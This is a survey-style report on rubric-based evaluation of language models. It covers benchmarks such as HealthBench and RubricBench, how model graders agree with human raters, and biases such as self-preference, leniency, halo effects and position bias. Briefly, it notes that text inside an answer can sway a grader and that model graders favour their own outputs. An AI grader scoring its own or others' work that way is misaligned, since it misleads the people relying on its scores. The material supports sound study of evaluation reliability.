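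Language models may be too ready to find fault with rubrics. Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by experts and damaged them in known ways, such as merging or deleting criteria. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. It also missed all 60 cases where the damage made criteria impossible to verify. A statistical classifier did better, at 75.0%, but it could compare each rubric with the undamaged original, which someone writing a new rubric doesn't have.

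The eight faults are therefore more useful as a checklist for the rubric's author than as a way to count defects. A model can suggest problems, but someone who knows the task has to decide which are real.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations on subjects from emergencies to global health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the benchmark involved 262 doctors from 60 countries and covers 26 specialties and 49 languages.

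The doctors' 48,562 criteria average roughly ten per conversation. Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions, which OpenAI calls axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness, and instruction following. Context awareness includes noticing that the user has left out an important detail.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. If someone asked about sudden chest pain, for example, a doctor might assign 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for a question about other symptoms, and −8 for advice to wait until morning. A model grader, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, including the negative ones, divided by the largest total an answer could earn.

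Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation, so they can be as specific as the ones for the returns question. OpenAI also published a 2025 chart of results for a smaller set of criteria that at least two physicians had validated. Seven models scored between 82.6% and 92.8% on this set, compared with 32.0% to 59.8% on the full test and 0% to 31.6% on a subset of hard conversations. The physician-validated criteria were therefore little help in telling which model was better, although a developer would still want to know if a new model failed them.

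HealthBench has two successors. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria, only about two per conversation. MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria, of which 39% are penalties, according to Dixit and Hosseini. Penalties may suit mental health, where making a harmful remark can matter more than leaving out a helpful one.

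*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* shows that OpenAI still used both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional for models it released in 2026. The professional version is deliberately difficult. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of its examples come from doctors trying to find weaknesses in the models. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. In July 2026 LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. That score is adjusted for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The site notes that Anthropic scores the test differently, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable.

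Doctors scored only 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, even with unlimited time and internet access. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that human-written answers also did not score highly on the expert rubrics in the original HealthBench. The models may have written better answers, but a doctor who lists everything an ideal answer should contain may also list more than doctors normally write. A high score shows that an answer contains what the rubric's writers asked for, but not whether it leaves patients better off.

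### Answers the author did not expect

A rubric built around one answer can give a low score to a different answer that is just as good. Suppose the chatbot replies, "Did the laptop stop working by itself, or was it dropped?" This is a reasonable question, because the policy covers faulty goods and the customer said only that the laptop "broke". The reply would earn at most 2 of the 10 points, all for clarity.

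Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it differs from the model solution. A weakly argued solution may still earn fewer points.

He suggests three ways to put this into a rubric. If only the conclusion is in dispute, the criterion can give credit for the argument, whatever conclusion it reaches. If another defensible decision changes the steps that follow, the rubric's author can write separate criteria for that route. Answers that take an unforeseen route should go to a human examiner.

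The separate route needs its own scoring rule. Nagl imagines an exam in which a threshold question is worth four points and the next step six. A candidate who defensibly answers "no" to the threshold question never reaches the next step, and so can earn only four of the ten points. But if the examiner marks this candidate out of four instead, a much shorter answer can get full marks. Nagl sees no automatic solution and leaves the rule to the examiner. The shop manager could write separate criteria for replies that ask a question first, such as whether the missing information would change the answer.

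Follow-on errors are a related problem. If a candidate gets an early step wrong and then reasons correctly from it, the later steps will also differ from the model solution. German courts don't allow examiners to penalise the same error again at each of those steps. Examiners have to judge the later reasoning against the candidate's earlier decision and penalise only new errors.

A shop has less reason to follow this rule. Suppose its chatbot wrongly says that the warranty has expired and then correctly explains how to pay for a repair. An exam might reward the second part as evidence of skill, but the customer would still pay for a repair that should have been free. The rule makes much more sense for measuring someone's ability than for measuring whether an answer is safe to use.

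### How far to split criteria

Splitting broad criteria usually makes them easier to judge, but splitting them too far can turn a rubric back into a keyword check. The manager could split "says that a refund follows if the repair fails" into "mentions a refund", "mentions a repair" and "mentions failure". A reply that said "You get a refund now, and a repair if the refund fails" would meet all three, even though it gets the connection between them wrong, and the original criterion was about that connection.

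The research Nagl reviews is mixed on how finely to divide criteria. Some studies found that splitting them further didn't always help. On four US law exams, the model agreed most closely with the professors when it used the most detailed rubric, but having it report a separate score for each element brought no further improvement. Nagl suggests one step for each thing the candidate is expected to do, with a few yes-or-no requirements under each step.

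Splitting a criterion also changes the scores. Under the shop's criterion "offers a free repair or replacement", answer C gets all 3 points for mentioning only the repair. If the manager split it into two criteria worth 1.5 points each, C would get 1.5 and A would still get 3. If the original criterion had required both, C would have gotten 0, and the same split would raise its score to 1.5.

Dixit and Hosseini tested this on a large scale. They split medical criteria that asked for "at least one of" or "all of" several things into equal parts, then had the same model regrade the same answers. On the affected conversations in HealthBench Professional, splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the answering model and the grader. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points. The effects reverse for penalties, and on MentalHealthBench,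 which has many of them, splitting raised most models' overall scores slightly.

The models' ranking never changed, so someone who only wants to know which model is best can worry less about bundled criteria than someone who has set a pass mark. Dixit and Hosseini advise authors to split bundled criteria, but they acknowledge that an author may have meant "at least one of". The manager might keep hers whole if she only wants to check that the customer knows the remedy is free.

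### Can a model write the rubric?

Rubrics take experts a long time to write. Nagl mentions a Chinese legal benchmark on which experts spent about three hours per task, including the rubric. A language model can draft a rubric in seconds, and the draft usually looks sensible.

RubricBench tests whether such drafts work. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which was better. They kept difficult pairs. In many, the worse answer was at least 50% longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. In others, a correct conclusion could hide faulty reasoning.

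Human annotators then wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each task. They saw only the instruction, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the better answer. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions.

Each model then judged which answer was better with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often it chose correctly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

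| Model grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human-written rubrics beat rubrics the models wrote themselves by 22 to 28 points. The grader was the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the criteria. More computing time didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics per task instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria per task.

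The model-written rubrics often failed to test what mattered in the request. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it scored an answer that assumed 3% above one that asked. Another model-written rubric, for an impossible programming request, penalised the answer that said the request was impossible.

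Across five methods of generating rubrics, between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these criteria "hallucinated", which seems too strong, since a criterion can be useful even if the annotators didn't think of it. It is more worrying that the best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria.

Accuracy plateaued at about 85% even with human-written rubrics. In some of the remaining errors, the grader identified a failed requirement but chose the answer anyway. Others probably involve pairs of answers on which reasonable people would disagree.

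The gap is presumably smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that fool graders. But in some tests, a model did worse with its own rubric than with none. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in areas such as maths and coding. GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with one it had written.

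That result applies only to rubrics written from the question alone, though it is often cited as a warning against generated rubrics in general. When GPT-4o also saw eight sample answers before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%, presumably because the samples showed it where answers differed. On a larger set of human preferences, however, GPT-4o did worse with a rubric based on samples (64.7%) than with no rubric (67.1%).

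Shen and colleagues improved the drafts further by revising them repeatedly. Whenever more than two of the eight sample answers met a criterion, the model split it into more specific ones. It then removed duplicates and criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers. The average rubric grew from about 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o's accuracy reached 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human preferences with weights that reduced the influence of overlapping criteria.

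The method did less well on RubricBench. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and got 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for rubrics the grader wrote in one go. An improvement on one set of questions does not always carry over to another.

### Learning criteria from human choices

Sun and colleagues came much closer to the human rubrics with a different approach. They argue that models describe good answers in general, but a useful criterion has to separate two plausible answers. The name of their approach comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line depends on the cases closest to it.

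They started with about 36,600 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences. For each pair, a language model proposed criteria that would tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. After merging duplicates, they had a bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small neural network learned which criteria suit which kind of request, and the system also learned a general weight for each. It compares two answers by adding up

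F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ shows which answer does better on criterion i and by how much, αᵢ is the criterion's relevance to the request, and wᵢ is its general weight. If F is positive, the first answer wins. The researchers then looked for pairs that the system still got wrong or barely got right, had a model write more near misses, and added criteria to handle them. They did three rounds of training. In use, the system picks six criteria for each request without seeing the answers.

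On RubricBench this reached 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics with the same grader. The gap was 0.3 points, down from 24.1 when the grader used its own rubrics.

The learned criteria and the human ones led to different results on 26.8% of the pairs. In one case, a user had asked for a self-introduction to be polished. The learned criteria favoured an answer with neatly arranged suggestions over one that rewrote the text because, unlike the human rubric, they didn't include a check for whether the answer had done what the user asked.

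The 0.3 warrants caution. When Sun and colleagues gave the selected criteria equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%, which means that much of the gain depends on the learned weights rather than on better-written criteria. RubricBench also took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the training and test data may still reflect the same annotators' preferences. On three more general tests, the system averaged 87.2%, barely above the 87.0% the same grader achieved with no rubric.

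The clearest weakness of the learned criteria is safety. On RubricBench's safety questions, the grader scored 83.8% with the learned criteria and 92.5% with the human ones. On the safety parts of two other tests, it did about 9 and 11 points worse with the learned criteria than with none. Knowing when an answer should refuse or warn may depend on rare cases that a collection of everyday preferences doesn't contain.

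A bank of general criteria might include "does not invent facts", but it can't include the rule that the shop gives refunds only after a repair has failed, so someone has to take that rule from the shop's policy.

### Dividing the work

For now, it makes sense for a model to draft the criteria and for someone who knows the task to decide on them. Tkachenko and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own system. It did better than the alternatives they tested, but its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.428 with those from expert rubrics. They recommend that experts always review its output, and say this still saves a great deal of time compared with starting from scratch.

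The most serious fault in a draft rubric may be a missing criterion, which the manager could overlook if she only reads for mistakes. She could first write down the two or three things she cares about most, then check whether the draft includes them. She should also be wary of letting a model expand her wording. Nagl cites a study in which such additions to human rubrics reduced agreement between the model's grades and human grades.

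He suggests that the model label each criterion with its source, such as the task, the model solution, the examiner's notes, or an assumption that the examiner must confirm. In the shop, "the reply gives the 14-day deadline for refunds" would be labeled an assumption. The manager would check the policy, find no such deadline, and delete the criterion before any correct reply lost points for leaving it out.

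## How does a grader apply a rubric, and how often is it right?

A good rubric still produces wrong scores if the grader misapplies it. To find out how often this happens, researchers compare the grader's verdicts with those of people who judge the same outputs against the same criteria. On clearly worded criteria, the best models are now about as accurate as trained annotators. These models make more mistakes on long records of an agent's work and on criteria that call for judgement.

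### A single grading run

Suppose a model checks answer C, "You can have it repaired free", against the criterion "Says that a refund follows if the repair fails". It receives the returns policy, the customer's question, the answer and the criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues give their grader only the answer and one criterion. This keeps each request short, but it works only if the criterion contains every fact needed to judge the answer.

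Autorubric, the grading software by Rao and Callison-Burch, sends each criterion in a separate request, so the shop's five criteria would take five requests per reply. The model returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with one or two sentences that cite evidence. Here the verdict should be "unmet", because the reply never mentions a refund. If the model had returned "met", it would have needed to quote a passage about refunds, and a simple program could have checked whether the reply contained that passage. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanation may be an after-the-fact justification, so a good quotation doesn't show how the model reached its verdict.

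The score can depend on how the rubric's author counts "cannot assess". If an answer has earned 6 of 8 points and the grader can't assess another criterion worth 2 points, excluding that criterion gives a score of 75%, while counting it as zero gives 60%.

A model may also give different verdicts when it grades the same answer twice. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna repeat 82 verdicts, and 71 came out the same. Many researchers therefore run the grader several times. Tkachenko and colleagues, for example, run theirs three times on each criterion and average the results.

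Finally, the shop's manager could calibrate the model by showing it a few replies she has marked herself, with about as many "met" as "unmet" verdicts so that it doesn't become biased toward passing replies. She should keep other marked replies back to test it on.

### Two measures of agreement

The simplest measure of a grader is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match people's. Accuracy can mislead when most criteria are met. In this invented example, people and a model each give 100 verdicts.

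| | Model: met | Model: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: met** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| **People: unmet** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The model agrees with people 86% of the time, but it marks half of the unmet criteria as met. A program that always answered "met" would agree with them 80% of the time.

Balanced accuracy averages the model's success rates on met and unmet criteria, so the more common kind doesn't dominate the score. The model is right on 76 of 80 met criteria (95%) and 10 of 20 unmet ones (50%), so its balanced accuracy is 72.5%. A program that always answers "met" gets 50%.

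Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

People say "met" 80% of the time and the model 86%. If their verdicts were independent, both would say "met" in 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8% of cases and "unmet" in 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8%, so they would agree 71.6% of the time by chance. With observed agreement of 0.86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

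### Research reports and coding runs

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test that uses balanced accuracy to compare graders on long outputs. It contains 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern coding runs, which are full records of an agent's commands, edits and failed attempts and average 49,400 tokens.

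Two groups of people judged every pair independently. They agreed on 90.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours. Eighteen models then judged the same pairs, and the table shows the balanced accuracy of six.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
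| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model matched the human annotators on research reports and came within about a point of them on coding runs. The human scores may be slightly too high, because the final labels are based partly on the annotators' own verdicts. The small Qwen model did nearly as well as the best models on reports but much worse on coding, where the evidence for one criterion can be scattered across a very long record.

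These results apply to unusually clean criteria, because Peng and colleagues removed any that depended on taste or missing information, or that combined several conditions. A rubric with the faults in the previous section's table would probably lead to more grading errors.

In most of the remaining errors, graders either accepted partial evidence as if the output had met the whole criterion or added requirements that weren't in the criterion. In one simplified example, a coding assistant rightly refused to paste a secret key but revealed the hidden instruction behind its refusal. The criterion required the assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, but the grader marked it as met because the assistant had refused to paste the key.

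The leading models also differed in strictness. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient and Claude stayed strict. Replacing one grader with another of similar accuracy may therefore change the scores noticeably.

Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same model helped, particularly on coding. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Further votes added little, because voting can only remove errors that vary from run to run, and a model may misread a criterion the same way every time.

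### Doctors, chemistry exams and research systems

Agreement is lower on health conversations. For a set of replies in HealthBench, two to five physicians judged whether each reply met certain consensus criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three current low-cost models on a sample of these replies. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority of physicians 70.4% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.6%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested five older models with HealthBench's own measure. All five scored above 0.6, within the range that HealthBench reported for good graders.

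These figures are plain accuracy or HealthBench's own score, so they aren't directly comparable with RuVerBench's. Some of the gap probably comes from the labels, which record the majority view of two to five doctors on questions where doctors can disagree, such as whether a reply asked for enough context or explained a risk clearly.

Giving the grader human-marked examples modestly improved its accuracy in a test on university chemistry. The RiceChem dataset contains 1,240 student answers to four exam questions, which teaching assistants had marked on 27 yes-or-no criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric with Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce 819 of these yes-or-no verdicts. It agreed with the teaching assistants on 78.0% of them without examples and 80.7% with five marked examples. The examples changed 54 verdicts from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong, taking the teaching assistants'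 marks as correct. Since several verdicts belong to the same student, the researchers didn't treat the gain as statistically established.

On RiceChem, RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, reached 86.8% after an earlier team trained it on marked answers. In September 2026, newer models given no examples still managed only 76.1% to 79.2%. Their errors may therefore come less from not knowing chemistry than from not knowing how these particular assistants marked, such as how much imprecision they forgave.

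Two competent graders can also lead to different conclusions about the systems they grade. Autorubric scored three research agents on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions and 931 criteria, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and once with Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the weighted share of criteria that each agent met.

| Research agent | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Graded by Gemini 3 Flash |
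|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Both graders produced the same ranking, but only Claude's verdicts showed a statistically significant difference between the top two. The graders gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items. OpenAI's agent scored 15 points higher when Gemini did the grading, so readers need to know which grader was used to interpret a published score.

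### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

Grading each criterion in a separate request lets the grader handle one question at a time, but it requires more computing. On RuVerBench, combining several criteria in one request made little consistent difference for research reports. On coding runs, every model that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy once a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

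The case for scoring each criterion in a separate request is weaker for short outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both separate and combined requests on essays, dialogue and chatbot replies, and their main conclusions held either way. The shop could reasonably put all five criteria into one request, after comparing the two methods on a sample of replies.

A grader that checks an answer piece by piece can also be worse at noticing omissions than one overall grader with a detailed rubric, according to a finding that the survey by Chen and colleagues cites from *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026). The current version of Zhang's paper shows that the result depends on what the grader splits up.

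Zhang gave models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported. In one design, the model split the candidate into claims and checked each one. In another, it made one overall judgement using a list of qualities that included completeness. In a third, it split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate covered them. The table shows accuracy on 400 answers, half of them incomplete, to ambiguous questions from the ASQA collection.

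| Grader | Checks each claim in the answer | Judges the answer as a whole | Checks for each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

The first design fails on Answer C because the answer's only claim, that the repair is free, is true. A grader that checks the answer's claims therefore finds nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 identified only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, but 87% when it worked through the reference. On a set of common misconceptions, where the bad answers were false, not just incomplete, checking the answer's own claims worked about as well as the overall judgement or slightly better.

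The test was somewhat artificial, because the complete answers were exact copies of the reference and the incomplete ones contained only half of it. The prompt for the overall judgement also mentioned completeness, while the main prompt for checking the answer's claims did not. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand to a looser standard, checking the answer's claims did better than the overall judgement.

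Even so, the result doesn't count against marking criteria separately, because criteria such as "Says that a refund follows if the repair fails" list what a good answer should contain, as the claims in a reference do, and so can catch an omission. A rubric that only checks whether everything in the answer is true is more likely to miss one. The shop could also add one overall question, such as whether the reply leaves out anything the customer needs, to catch omissions the manager hadn't foreseen.

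### Specialised decision models

A newer kind of grader, called a decision model, takes an answer and a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with the three low-cost language models from their HealthBench test. All five judged 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, taken from seven public collections with human marks.

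Jev judged the whole set for about six cents. Across the set-ups, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long.

The accuracy difference was small. When the language models graded one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly worse in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly better in 4. Decider was significantly worse in 5 and significantly better in 8. The other comparisons showed no significant difference, though many were too imprecise to show that the graders were equally good.

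Decision models mostly made the same mistakes as language models, even though they work differently. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, all on criteria with rating scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors may be defensible, since the human raters disagreed with each other on most of Jev's.

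Graders share some of the same errors, which limits how much a second one can help. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model kept its confident verdicts and passed the doubtful ones to a low-cost language model. This often cut the cost by more than half, but it beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 points. Taking a majority vote across the graders didn't clearly improve results either.

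Peng and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs. But accurate graders make few errors, so even this much overlap can exceed what chance would produce. If two independent graders were each wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong in only about 4% of the cases that either got wrong. Peng and colleagues also counted all errors, while Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident ones.

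Specialised graders also do best on material similar to their training data. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) trained an open grader that chose the right level 75.4% of the time on new rubrics from the same sources as its training data, compared with 57.1% for Jev. But on eight other sets of human marks, Jev was more accurate on six, including HealthBench. Anyone choosing a grader should therefore test it on their own rubric.

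### What grading errors do to a total

Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time on both met and unmet criteria. A chatbot that meets 80% of its criteria gets credit for 90% of those, or 72% of all criteria. It also gets undeserved credit for 10% of the unmet criteria, or another 2%, so its apparent pass rate is 74%. A chatbot that meets 60% of its criteria gets 54% plus 4%, or 58%.

The better chatbot still comes first, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. In general, this kind of error multiplies the gap by twice the balanced accuracy minus one, which here is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The Qwen model's balanced accuracy on coding runs was 71.6%, which would shrink a true gap of 20 points to about 9.

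With a pass mark of 75%, the first chatbot would fail because its apparent pass rate is 74%, although its true rate is 80%. If a human-marked sample has established the grader's two error rates, subtracting 10 percentage points from the apparent rate and dividing the result by 0.8 gives the true rate.

A score for a single reply is much less reliable than a mean score over thousands of replies, where independent errors largely average out. If a grader is right about each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of judging all ten criteria for a reply correctly.

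This is the easy case, because the grader makes the same proportion of errors on both chatbots. Suppose instead that the second chatbot's style leads the grader to wrongly pass 30% of that chatbot's unmet criteria, compared with only 10% of the first one's. If the first truly meets 65% of its criteria and the second 60%, the grader will score them at 62% and 66%, ranking the worse chatbot first. Grading more replies won't correct this ranking and will only make it look more certain.

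### Halo effects, leniency and severity

Broad coverage in a long answer can create a halo effect that raises the grader's score. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a computational chemistry report for a user who wanted to know how to apply an electric field to a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general software settings, with only a few sentences on the user's problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 overall, while the human score was 5.87.

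Specific criteria help on some tasks, but they don't always make a grader look past a good impression. On one set of research reports, adding a rubric raised the graders' average agreement with experts' preferences from 54.8% to 70.8%, but agreement fell on the content of scientific surveys and on medical reviews. Scoring each criterion in a separate request may also help, but the support for this comes mainly from long coding runs, where the difficulty of finding evidence could also explain the improvement.

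Leniency is a general tendency to mark too high. In an Autorubric test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 artificial chatbot conversations an average of 0.17 above the reference marks on a scale from 0 to 1. It detected 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A language model had produced the reference marks, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the grader agrees with people.

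Models can also grade too harshly. On six of seven collections with rating scales, Jev and all three language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison gave lower marks on average than the human raters. The difference was largest on essays by English learners. Human raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the language models each put at most 4.2% there. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention.

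The remedy for both faults is to compare the grader's average mark with people's on a sample, then adjust the marks or show the grader examples. Examples helped on RiceChem, but their effect was mixed in the test with artificial conversations. Removing them there lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.6 for Gemini, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each set-up ran only once, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

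### Self-preference

Models tend to favour their own outputs. To measure this, Pombal and colleagues needed criteria with indisputable answers, so they used coding tests and instructions that a program could check. They counted how often each grader marked failed criteria as met. Dividing the rate for the grader's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs gives 1 if there is no self-preference.

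On the coding tests, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. This overstates the problem, because GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall and both error rates were small. Most of the other graders had ratios between 1 and 2.3. On the instructions, 11 of 12 graders had ratios above 1, but only two results were statistically significant.

HealthBench has no indisputable answers, so Pombal and colleagues compared each grader with the majority verdict of five models from different families. GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points, and the largest distortion was about 10 points, enough to change the order of leading models. Negative criteria and criteria about communication or emergency referrals were more vulnerable to this bias than criteria about accuracy. Some graders, including Llama 4 Maverick, were harder on their own outputs than on others'.

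The best-supported remedy for self-preference is a panel of graders from different model families. On the checkable instructions, a majority vote of five graders reduced the bias without lowering accuracy, though some remained. Leaving out criteria on which graders often disagreed also helped, but having graders reason more did not.

A panel's accuracy depends on its members. In the Autorubric test, a panel of three models was less accurate (57.1%) than its best member alone (60.4%), probably because one of the others was right only 19.4% of the time. If only one company's models are under test, a single good grader from another model family may be simpler.

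### Wording and order

The survey by Chen and colleagues cites studies in which small changes to a rubric's wording changed safety graders' verdicts on the same behaviour. Changes to the general instructions also had an effect. When Peng and colleagues told graders to insist on explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy on coding runs rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi was the strongest of the six models in that test.

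A prompt that works for one grader may make another less accurate. The remedy is to try several wordings on human-marked examples and keep the best one. Text inside an answer can also sway a grader.

The order in which a rubric lists its levels can also affect the score, because some models choose certain positions in the list more often than others. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated five described levels so that each appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased grader would choose each position 20% of the time. When judging news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B was biased towards the first position, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias.

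Changing the order of the levels changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the grader and the task. The bias was often strongest on scales with two levels, such as yes or no, or with nine. When a prompt contained several criteria, their order also affected the scores, which is another reason to consider a separate request for each criterion.

The remedy is to shuffle the options and average the marks over several runs. In 8 of 12 comparisons, this brought marks closer to human ratings than repeating one order the same number of times, and it never made them significantly worse. It helped most with strongly biased graders. For the graders that benefited, three random orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%.

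## How is a fluent but invented answer detected?

Answer B in the returns example reads well, and a grader who had never seen the shop's policy would have no reason to doubt its Section 4.2. The usual way to expose an invention like this is to split the answer into small claims and check each one against a source. When there is no source, researchers look for signs that the model was guessing. They can also change the scoring so that guessing no longer gives the model an advantage.

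### Unsupported claims and false claims

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that the supplied source or the world doesn't support. Those are two separate faults. Suppose a town archive holds this note on an imaginary bridge:

"Tarn Bridge, designed by Ada Lund, opened in 1931. It is 240 metres long and carries one railway track. Heavy trains have been banned since 1988, when inspectors found cracks."

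Asked to summarise the note, a model writes:

"Tarn Bridge opened in 1931. Its designer, Ada Lund, won a national prize for it. The bridge is 240 metres long and carries two railway tracks."

The note doesn't mention a prize, so even if Lund won one, the claim lacks grounding, meaning support from the source the answer should be based on. A claim can also be grounded but false, as "opened in 1931" would be if the archivist had mistyped the opening year.

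Whether an unsupported claim is a worse fault than a false one depends on the purpose of the answer. A shop's chatbot should promise only what the shop's policy allows, so grounding comes first. Someone who asks a general question about a bridge wants a true answer, wherever the facts are recorded. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) measures support by a source that users trust, because sources can conflict and a single "global truth" is hard to establish.

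Definitions of hallucination vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, uses "extrinsic" for departures from the training data and treats factual accuracy separately. Under that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data isn't hallucinating, although its answer is wrong.

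### Checking an answer claim by claim

The first step is to split the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. Whole sentences are too large to check as single claims. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

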